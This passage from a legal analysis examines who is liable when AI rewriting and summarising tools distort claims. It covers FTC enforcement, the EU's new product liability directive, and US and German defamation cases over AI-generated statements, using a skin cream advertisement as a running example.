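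A much better objection is that the FTC had shown that subscribers generated suspicious numbers of reviews, but not that any of the reviews reached a consumer. Nobody could have had 39,200 real experiences with handbags and watches in a month, so Rytr's records might have given it reason to suspect fraud. A complaint could satisfy even the FTC's narrower test if it included published fakes and evidence that Rytr had ignored such warning signs. Ferguson himself accepted that a toolmaker can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, how a customer will use its product.

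No court ruled on the FTC's original case against Rytr or on its 2025 decision to set the order aside. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* notes that setting aside a settlement is unusual, particularly when the company hasn't asked for it. The firm also expects that states may bring more cases under their own consumer protection laws. Toolmakers therefore can't rely on the 2025 decision as a permanent exemption.

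### What Rytr means for a rewriting tool

Under the 2025 reasoning, the toolmakers in the skin cream example would probably not be liable, because summarisers and caption tools have many lawful uses and their makers know nothing about the cream.

The older cases fit the company and the agency better, because both gave the influencer a false claim to repeat, much as the manufacturer gave shops a deceptive list price. The FTC has said that the originator of a false claim is liable if it had reason to expect that the claim might deceive consumers, so the company could be responsible on this ground as well as under the Guides.

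The debate over Rytr was about customers who might want to deceive people, but an advertiser can violate section 5 without intending to. Suppose a toolmaker's own tests show that its rewriting tool regularly turns cautious health claims into firm ones, and it sells the tool to health advertisers without a warning. The toolmaker would have some reason to know that its customers will publish deceptive claims. Neither the 2024 complaint nor the 2025 order deals with this situation, and whether the toolmaker would be liable remains an open question.

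A toolmaker is also responsible for its own advertising. The 2025 order cites the FTC's case against DoNotPay as the kind of enforcement that will continue. DoNotPay was accused of deceiving consumers about what its AI service could do. If the summariser's maker promised that the tool "never changes your meaning", the maker would need evidence for that.

### The binding rule on fake reviews

Since October 2024, the FTC has also had a binding rule on reviews and testimonials (16 CFR Part 465). A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), which reproduces the rule.

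The rule prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews and testimonials that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. A business that buys such reviews, or spreads such testimonials about its own products, violates the rule if it knew or should have known they were false.

The skin cream caption probably falls outside the rule, because it exaggerates a trial rather than anyone's experience. That would change if the caption tool wrote, "I've used this for weeks and my itching has gone," and the influencer had never opened the jar. She could be liable for selling a false testimonial. The company could be liable too if it should have known the testimonial was false, for instance because it had never sent her the cream.

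Federal Trade Commission staff advise businesses not to supply the text of a testimonial unless they have a reasonable basis to believe it matches the person's experience. This advice applies directly to an agency that has an AI tool write first-person posts for influencers. The staff also say that businesses have no general duty to investigate every review of their products but should follow up on red flags, such as a review that describes the wrong product.

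The rule does not cover people who only misstate their opinion, for example by claiming to like a cream they dislike. It also gives consumers no right to sue, and courts have long read the FTC Act the same way. The injured reader in the skin cream example would have to sue under another law.

### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies on the day it dropped the Rytr order. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the two actions as a shift in enforcement from the technology that can produce fake reviews to the businesses that publish them. The cases that followed fit this interpretation.

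In April 2026, the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children taller. TruHeight had advertised "The Only Supplement Clinically Proven to Help Height Growth", a claim the FTC considered unsubstantiated. The FTC also alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star customer reviews and that bots had posted software-generated comments from fake profiles. TruHeight had bought more than 150 of these profiles and used AI to help produce the comments, according to Truth in Advertising's *Consumer Basics*.

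The FTC charged TruHeight and its two chief executives, but not the maker of the software. Its final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but suspended most of it once the defendants paid $750,000, because they could not afford the full amount. The case shows that "clinically proven" can cost an advertiser a lot of money, but it doesn't show what would happen if an AI tool added those words to an honest claim. TruHeight's alleged conduct was also far more deliberate than anything in the skin cream example.

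A month later, the US Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service under the reviews rule and other laws. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, they alleged that the company posed as a home repair business but employed no technicians. Again, the defendants were the business and its owner.

The FTC may still extend liability to some companies that help others deceive. In September 2026, it asked for public comment on whether to change its rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, or to take other action against platforms whose ad-optimisation practices may help such scams, according to Newsroom America. An earlier proposal for the same rule would have covered suppliers only if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use their goods or services for impersonation. Ferguson cited that condition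 in his dissent as support for requiring knowledge in the Rytr case.

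## Product liability for AI tools and their components

The injured reader in the skin cream example cannot sue under the FTC Act, and would have to prove that someone was careless to win a negligence claim. Product liability could solve both problems, because injured people can bring the claim themselves and liability is strict. It might also apply to the toolmakers, who are largely not liable under US advertising law.

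The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends these rules to software. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text gave December 9, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products.

### What the injured person must prove

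A claimant (the injured person who sues) must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. All three are difficult to establish when the claim concerns a faulty AI rewrite.

| Element | Requirement in the directive | Difficulty for a faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Physical goods, electricity or software | The tool is a product, but the text it writes is information |
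| Defect | The product is less safe than the public has a right to expect | Inaccurate text is not always unsafe |
| Damage | Death, injury, damage to property or loss of private data | Most bad rewrites only cost money or reputation |
| Causation | The defect caused the damage | Other tools and people acted between the rewrite and the injury |

### A tool is a product, but a text is not

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. All four tools in the skin cream example count as products if their makers supply them commercially. Free and open-source software is exempt when people develop or supply it outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial tool is still liable for defects in that software.

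The main obstacle to applying product liability rules is that information is not a product. The rules therefore don't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books, or to a phrase such as "Clinically proven to stop itching", which is also content.

The leading European case on this distinction is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VI v KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper published a column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column said to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, according to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

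The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courthouse News reported that neither the publisher nor the printer was strictly liable. *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by the barristers' chambers 2tg, explains that a defect must lie in the product's inherent characteristics. Nothing was wrong with the newspaper as an object, and the court regarded the advice as a service. The reader could still sue under other rules, such as negligence.

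US courts had reached a similar result 30 years earlier. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. It also held that the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, had no duty to investigate whether its contents were accurate.

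Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished them from the mushroom guide. It compared a chart to a compass, because both are technical tools, and the guide to a book about how to use a compass. The court added that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the intended result.

### Can a tool's behaviour be the defect?

The reader could try to avoid *KRONE* by suing over the summariser instead of the caption, arguing that the defect is the software's tendency to turn cautious claims into firm ones. That tendency is inherent to the tool, as *KRONE* requires. The newspaper had no comparable flaw, because a person had chosen its words. The directive's introduction also describes software as "capable of causing damage through its execution".

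Toolmakers could reply that running the software hurt nobody. The reader was injured by believing a sentence, as in the horseradish case. If claimants could call any false sentence a malfunction of the machine that wrote it, the exclusion for information would mean very little. A toolmaker would be strictly liable if its product wrote "hours" instead of "minutes", even though a columnist who made the same mistake would not be.

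The directive covers some products that cause harm through information. Its examples include a navigation system that depends on traffic data and a smoke alarm that fails to give a warning. However, people use these products for guidance or protection, and a general summariser serves neither purpose. A tool that turns hospital records into instructions for patients comes much closer.

A claimant would also have a stronger case with evidence that the tool repeatedly makes the same kind of error, because a pattern looks more like a defect than like a single piece of wrong information. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

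### When a rewriting tool is defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect. A summariser that writes dull or incomplete summaries works poorly, but that alone does not make it defective.

Courts have to consider how the maker presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and who its intended users are. Foreseeable use includes some carelessness, such as a lapse of concentration. A toolmaker would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee busy employees forwarding summaries without reading them. Courts also consider how other products are likely to affect the tool, and the maker of a summariser can expect some users to feed it machine-translated text.

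A toolmaker could not escape liability for a defective product by warning that "AI can make mistakes", because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. It also could not blame the randomness of its model, because under the directive a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

It is still hard to say how many errors would make a tool defective. All the models that Belem and colleagues tested sometimes clearly changed the certainty of the text. A court might accept this in a general writing assistant but not in a tool sold to hospitals. The claimant can't win just by pointing to a competitor with a lower error rate, because the fact that a better product exists does not by itself prove a defect.

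Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, whether or not the manufacturer had it. Researchers have published measurements of certainty distortion, so toolmakers would struggle to use this defence.

### Model developers, app makers and modified tools

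A summariser is often one company's app built on another company's language model, which makes the model a component of the app. If a defect in the model makes the app defective, the injured person can claim from both companies. The app maker can't avoid liability by showing that the defect was in the model.

The model developer has a defence if the fault lies in the app's design or in the app maker's instructions. If the app maker adds a standing instruction to sound confident and never hedge, for example, the model developer could argue that this instruction caused the defect. To prove it, the developer would need to know the instruction, which it may never have seen.

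Pasting text from one tool into another does not make the tools components of each other. The summariser in the skin cream example receives the translation tool's text but does not contain the translation tool. Each toolmaker is therefore responsible for defects in its own product, and the reader has to connect a particular defect to the injury.

Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A large app maker may agree by contract not to recover money from a small software supplier whose component caused the harm, but no contract can limit what either of them owes the injured person.

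Many toolmakers are based outside the EU. When one is, the injured person can also claim from the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If they can't identify any such company, they can ask a distributor to name one or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month.

Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or worsens an existing one.

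If the agency retrained a general writing tool to produce health advertisements and offered it to clients, it might meet both conditions. It could still avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part of the tool it had not changed. The influencer does not become a manufacturer by rewriting the agency's copy, because editing the text does not change the tool.

Ordinary use of a tool doesn't make someone a manufacturer either. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who prepares client letters with ChatGPT. In his view, she remains liable under existing rules for mistakes in the letters, but she has not put a product on the market. The marketing assistant's employer is in much the same position.

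Substantial modifications also affect which law applies. Many rewriting tools were on sale before December 9, 2026, and a routine update will not bring them under the new directive. But if an update changes a tool substantially, the directive treats the result as a new product from the date of the update.

### Getting the evidence

The injured reader has seen only the caption and doesn't know which tools produced it. Once they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A toolmaker might have to hand over its tests of how often the tool strengthens health claims and error reports from other customers. The court can protect trade secrets and must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form.

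The directive also contains several presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Possible example in a rewriting chain |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect | A toolmaker withholds its test results |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | A tool lacks a logging function that the law requires |
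| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | Defect | A tool multiplies every dose in a patient leaflet by ten |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | A patient takes the dose in the leaflet and is poisoned |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody outside the company can explain why the model dropped a warning |

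The last presumption was written with AI in mind. The directive gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. But comparing the summariser's input with its output requires no knowledge of the model, so a court with both texts might decide that the proof isn't excessively difficult.

The directive's disclosure rules have two gaps that matter for rewriting chains. A defendant only has to disclose evidence it has, so a toolmaker that keeps no copies of its customers' texts can't supply them. The company and the agency are more likely to have the intermediate versions, but if the reader sues only a toolmaker, whether they have to disclose anything depends on national law.

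### Why lost money or reputation is usually not enough

The European Union directive covers death, personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property other than the defective product itself or property used only for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. Someone whose rewriting tool irreversibly garbled their family records might therefore have a claim, but a company with a garbled trial report would not.

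Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. Pure economic loss is lost money that does not result from injury, damaged property or lost data. A company cannot claim for any damage of its own, because only individuals can. The table shows how these rules apply to losses that the caption might cause.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's medical bills | Yes | They result from an injury |
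| The reader's lost wages while ill | Yes | They result from an injury |
| The price of a cream that did not work | No | Only money is lost |
| The company's cost of withdrawing the advertisement | No | Only money is lost, and a company can't claim |
| The influencer's lost followers and contracts | No | Harm to reputation and income is not covered damage |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same distinction for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

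The limit reflects the directive's purpose of protecting people's health and property. It also prevents an almost unlimited number of claims over one false sentence, which can cost thousands of people small sums. Businesses can often allocate such losses in their contracts, and the directive does not affect claims under contract or other liability rules. US courts draw a similar line under the economic loss rule.

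This excludes most of the damage described so far. The lawyers whose citations were invented lost money and professional standing, and the misquoted politician suffered at most harm to his reputation. None of them could have claimed against a toolmaker under this directive, even if its software was clearly at fault.

### How far member states have got

EU countries must turn the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

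Germany has since passed its law. According to Januschewsky, parliament adopted it on October 8 and it appeared in the official gazette on October 27. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until November 12, but as of December 4 the government had not put a bill before parliament.

These delays could affect claims, because people generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. In a country that hasn't passed a new law, courts would apply the old one and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. A reader in Austria could therefore have a weaker claim than a reader in Germany who saw the same caption.

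The laws will also differ once every country has one. Finland's draft contains no development risk defence, while Germany and several other countries keep it (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption about complex cases. It is unclear whether the directive allows this. Even in Germany, courts still have to work out when a software error justifies compensation (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

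The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Centre-right members opposed this, arguing that the AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly, was enough.

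### Rulings and bills in the United States

The United States has no equivalent law, so courts decide case by case whether software is a product. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, finds that most courts have examined individual design features instead of asking whether a whole platform or app is a product.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed product liability claims to proceed only as far as they concerned defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

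Conway's distinction leaves the injured reader with the same problem as *KRONE* does. The lack of an age check is clearly part of an app's design. "Stops itching" is an expression, but the summariser's tendency to produce such expressions could be a defect in the app. Hilbert notes that courts lack a clear basis for separating product from speech when the words themselves cause the harm.

In another case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube. The judge had distinguished design decisions from decisions to publish other people's content, for which platforms have legal immunity. Because the verdict was based on negligence, it does not settle whether software is a product under strict liability.

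Hilbert proposes tracing responsibility through the human decisions that shaped an AI system's output. These include choosing what the model would optimise for, selecting its training data, writing the standing instructions and typing the prompt. Each person's share would depend on how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm. This works best for a single system. In a rewriting chain, each tool has its own set of these decisions, and Hilbert acknowledges that how to divide responsibility among many contributors remains unresolved.

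Under the general US rule, as summarized in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which courts often consult, a component supplier is liable only if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration makes that product defective. A company that supplies a sound general-purpose model would not be liable just because a customer built a dangerous app with it. In *Garcia*, Conway let a component claim against Google proceed because the mother had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

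Two bills from 2025 would settle some of these questions in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. A business that substantially modified an AI system it uses could be liable as a developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers disclose how the tools work and where they fail. In late October 2026, Hilbert wrote that courts were still working without any unifying federal legislation.

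### Applying the rules to the skin cream

Suppose the injured reader lives in Germany and all four tools came onto the market after December 8, 2026. The injury is a covered form of damage, so the reader can claim medical costs and lost earnings.

The reader then has to choose whom to sue. The makers of the summariser and the caption tool are the most likely defendants, because their tools strengthened the claim most. The translation tool only changed "may" to "can", and it would be hard to show that this made a product unsafe.

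The court must then decide whether the claim concerns defective software or false information. If the reader's only evidence is the caption, the court will probably treat the claim as one about false information and dismiss it. The reader needs test results or similar cases showing that the tool regularly removes limits from medical claims. Even this evidence might not be enough, because the tools in the example are general writing tools.

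Causation is also difficult to prove. The reader must show that they would have continued the treatment if the caption had been accurate. The rewrite did not injure someone who would also have stopped after reading "may reduce itching in some adults". The assistant and the agency failed to read the text, but a liable toolmaker still owes the full amount, because the directive does not allow a reduction for the acts or omissions of third parties. The reader's own fault can reduce the damages, and a court might well find fault in someone who gave up a prescribed treatment because of an influencer's post.

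The reader may have a better claim over the cream itself. It is undoubtedly a product, and courts consider how a manufacturer presents a product when deciding whether it is defective. *KRONE* would be less of an obstacle, because the newspaper was giving advice about horseradish, whereas the company is promoting its own cream. If the reader used the cream in place of the treatment, they could argue that the company had presented it as a substitute and so made it unsafe for people with a serious skin disease.

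The company would reply that a cream is not unsafe merely because it doesn't work, so the claim belongs under advertising or contract law. It could also argue that a caption on someone else's account is not part of how the company presents the cream. This argument would be weak if the company had approved the caption, and stronger if the influencer's tool had added "proven" without the company's knowledge.

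## Publishers who repeat a false statement

Someone whom an AI summary falsely describes as a criminal usually has to sue for defamation, because product liability rarely covers harm to reputation. Courts developed defamation law with repeated statements in mind, since damaging stories often reach the public through people who heard them from someone else.

Suppose the trial report in the skin cream example also includes the true statement that a rival manufacturer published its side-effect data late. The summariser turns this into "Rival hid side effects". The marketing assistant and the agency forward it, the influencer posts it, and the rival loses customers.

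### Repeating a statement and delivering it

Under the general US rule, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had published it first. Naming the source is usually no defence. A newspaper that prints "According to the agency, the rival hid side effects" normally has to defend the claim that the rival hid them, even if the agency made the accusation.

"Publication" means communicating the statement to anyone other than the person it is about. The marketing assistant's email to the agency is therefore a publication, although it does little damage by itself. The first publisher can also be liable for harm from later repetition that they authorised or should have expected.

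The law treats distributors more leniently. A bookshop or library that only delivers other people's words is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that they are defamatory. It can't read every book or control what writers say. The skin cream company's assistant forwarded the summary unread, but the company would struggle to claim this protection because it produced the summary with its own tool.

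US courts treat someone who repeats a false statement "as if they had published it first", but they still require proof of fault. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, but a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Failing to investigate is not usually enough to show actual malice. A handler who forwards an accusation unread may therefore be negligent without acting with actual malice, so a public figure may have no claim against a chain of people who never read the text.

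In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about altered quotations, the US Supreme Court held that deliberately changing someone's words is a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. A rewrite that turns "published late" into "hid" would meet that test, but many small changes in certainty would not.

### Whose words are in an AI summary?

Two German courts gave different answers to this question within four days. The first case began in January 2026 with Google searches for a Munich publishing house and the word "scam", which Google had suggested. Google's AI Overview, a summary of the search results, opened with "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. The AI had confused the publisher with unrelated businesses. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

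On May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, banned Google from repeating most of the claims and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation. The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because the AI had organised and worded the answer itself and had added claims that were in none of the linked pages.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the overview was a complete statement that gave users no particular reason to check it, and compared these users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. It also pointed out that the publisher could not sue the linked websites over something they had never written. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, there might be no one to hold responsible for a false claim that took some checking to disprove.

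The ruling is only an interim injunction, which does not require fault under German law, whereas a claim for damages generally does. The publisher had also complained to Google beforehand, so the judges did not have to decide whether the duty to check starts only with a complaint. Google said it would appeal, as Foo reported in *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026).

On June 1, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two cases. The court reasoned that users understand an AI summary as information from other websites, for which the search engine only provides the technical framework. Both rulings could stand, because whether a summary is Google's advertising is a different legal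 question from whether it damages a reputation, but the two courts clearly disagreed about whose words a summary contains.

Like the Munich overview, a rewriting tool writes new sentences. The Munich court expected Google to be able to compare its overview with the underlying websites, and a summariser's maker could add a similar check more easily, because the user supplies the source. But the summariser gives its text to one customer, who decides whether to publish it. SKW Schwarz, another law firm, explains that providers lose their special protection when people take the output as the provider's own statement. Followers who read "Rival hid side effects" on the influencer's account would take it as her statement or the company's, without knowing the summariser existed.

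The toolmaker is therefore hard to classify as a publisher, but it isn't much like a bookshop either, because the summariser supplied the word "hid" and a bookshop doesn't change the author's text.

### Lawsuits in the United States

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River also alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim.

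Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and a letter put its damages at more than $24 million. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a judge sent it back to state court because Google had acted too late, according to *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026). The ruling decided only which court should hear the case. According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Wolf River's case is considerably stronger because the company can prove economic losses.

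In another case, James Keene alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". He says that Wikipedia's article made no such claim. If he is right, the AI made up both the life sentence and the attribution, and readers had reason to think that Google was only repeating Wikipedia. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the suit proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a blog post. Google had not yet responded to the amended complaint.

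In a third case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 false statements by Google's AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026. Starbuck had sent Google's legal department two written complaints before the first of the 22 statements appeared. Adams reasoned that if the complaints identified the false claims and the responsible employees then did nothing, this could be evidence of actual malice. Google also relied on its disclaimers, but Adams left that argument for later because the court did not yet know which disclaimers users had seen.

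The decision shows only that Starbuck's claim is conceivable, which is all Delaware law requires at this stage. He will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Adams even accepted for now an allegation that the AI had admitted giving 2.8 million users false information about Starbuck, though the AI could have invented that figure too.

OpenAI won a similar case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, ChatGPT had given a journalist a false answer accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling funds. Adams explains that the Georgia court found that a reasonable reader would not have believed the answer in those circumstances. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

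The first of these reasons weakens as a text moves along a chain. The journalist used a chatbot that displayed warnings. If he had published the answer, his readers would have seen the same accusation under a reporter's name, with no warning.

### Section 230 and reworded text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, can block a defamation claim before a court considers fault. It bars treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information counts as one of its content providers.

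The immunity also protects ordinary users. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had posted someone else's article online. The repetition rule therefore has much less effect online, though it still applies to printed newspapers.

The dispute is over how much a company can change a text before it becomes a content provider. Under *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision by the Ninth Circuit, a website can correct spelling or shorten a user's post and keep its immunity. But an editor who removes "not" from "did not steal the artwork" loses immunity, because the edit creates the libel. The table shows how this reasoning applies to three AI rewrites of customer comments about a builder. In this hypothetical, the builder took no money and nobody sued him.

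| Comment the tool received | Text it produced | Case for immunity |
|---|---|---|
| "He stole my deposit." | "A customer reports that he stole a deposit." | Strong, because the customer made the accusation |
| "He may owe me my deposit." | "He stole a customer's deposit." | Weak, because the tool added the theft |
| "He finished late." | "The state sued him for fraud." | Very weak, because the tool invented the lawsuit |

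Supporters of immunity can argue that a summary is a longer version of the text excerpts that search engines have always shown, and that it draws on other people's pages. They can also argue that if toolmakers were liable for every accusation they summarised, they might suppress accurate criticism to be safe. These arguments work for the first comment in the table but not for the other two, where the customer never made the damaging claim.

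Volokh and Bambauer's *Can AI Libel You?* argues that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) similarly says that courts distinguish between hosting someone else's content and contributing materially to it. Immunity is much easier to establish when another person wrote everything, as in *Doe v. Snap*, which Goldman describes in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*.

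The *Starbuck* ruling doesn't settle the question, because Google's three arguments for dismissal did not include Section 230. The *Roommates* test seems the most sensible one for a rewriting tool, but a court can apply it only by comparing the tool's output with the text it received. If nobody kept that text, the court may be unable to tell whether the tool repeated a libel or created one.

The test also has the awkward effect of making handlers legally safer if they leave a text alone, even if they never read it. An influencer who reposts someone else's accusation word for word may be immune, but she may not be if she runs it through a caption tool that makes the accusation worse.

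### The syndicated summer reading list

In 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a supplement called "Heat Index". Ten of the 15 books on its summer reading list did not exist, although they were attributed to real authors. One was a novel attributed to Isabel Allende. Section 230 would not have protected the newspapers' print editions. The table shows how each participant explained its part.

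| Participant | Explanation | Check it could have made |
|---|---|---|
| Marco Buscaglia, freelance writer | He sometimes used AI for background and normally checked the results, but had not done so this time | Look up each title |
| King Features, syndicate | It had a strict policy against AI-created content, and he had not disclosed his use of AI | Look up a few titles before distribution |
| Chicago Sun-Times | Its owner assumed that the supplement had gone through an editorial process | Have an editor read the list |
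| The Philadelphia Inquirer | The use of AI violated its own policies | Have an editor read the list |

None of the three organisations described checking the titles, and the Inquirer could not apply its policy if nobody there knew that AI had been used. The Sun-Times acknowledged that it had not told readers the supplement came from another company, so readers had good reason to think its own journalists had chosen the books.

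The list probably defamed nobody, since crediting a novelist with a book she didn't write is unlikely to damage her reputation. If it had falsely accused her of plagiarism, though, Buscaglia, King Features and both newspapers would each have published the accusation, and she could have sued any of them. As a well-known author, she might have had to prove actual malice, which would have been difficult if none of them had looked at the claim. A little-known author would usually have to prove only negligence.

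The newspapers might also have used the wire service defence, which some US states recognise. In *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), the Florida Supreme Court protected a newspaper that reprinted a story from a reputable news agency. The defence applies if the newspaper had no reason to doubt the story and did not change it substantially. King Features is known for comics and columns, so a court would have to decide whether it was similar enough to a news agency. A newspaper that used its own AI tool to shorten the supplement could lose the defence if the tool changed what the accusation meant.

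### Disclosure under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. Violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

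The rule would probably cover a news report about the skin cream trial. It is less certain to cover an advertisement, because the main purpose of an advertisement is to sell the cream, and a list of novels is probably not a matter of public interest.

The rule also fits poorly when one person uses the AI and another publishes the text, as with "Heat Index". Even a publisher with a strict policy can be unaware that a writer has used AI. The Australian website Crikey took down a series of articles after a writer broke its policy by using ChatGPT while editing, as Tobitt reported in *AI journalism mistakes* (2026).

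The Act does not define human review or specify how a publisher must prove it. The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content is not binding, as Grünecker notes, and European Commission guidelines don't bind the courts either. The first draft of the code, from December 2025, is still useful because it lists what publishers relying on the exception should record: who held editorial responsibility, how they organised the review, when they approved the text and which version they approved. Recording the version would help catch changes made after the review.

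Suppose a health magazine uses AI to summarise the skin cream trial, and an editor clicks "approve" without opening the summary. The magazine accepts editorial responsibility and records the editor's name and the date. It could argue that Article 50(4) requires only a "process of human review", or that the editor exercised control because she could have stopped the article.

A regulator could reply that the exception makes sense only if someone examined the text, because otherwise readers would lose the AI label and get nothing in return. This is the better interpretation, but it would be hard to enforce because an unread article and a carefully checked one can have identical approval records. A log showing that the editor approved 60 articles in ten minutes would be stronger evidence that the articles went unread.

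A reviewer may miss the error even in a genuine review, because the Act doesn't require the reviewer to compare the text with its source. An editor who carefully read "Trial: cream stops itching" would probably satisfy the exception without seeing the trial report.

Grünecker argues that the code supports the Berlin court's approach because it doesn't treat everything an AI model produces as written by its provider. But rules about labelling AI text don't determine who is liable when the text is false. LG München I noted that the AI Act gives an affected person only a right to complain to a regulator and leaves their other legal remedies intact. A magazine that relied on the labelling exception could therefore still face a defamation claim. It would also find it hard to argue that it was only a distributor, because it had accepted editorial responsibility to avoid the label.

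## Dividing the duty along the supply chain

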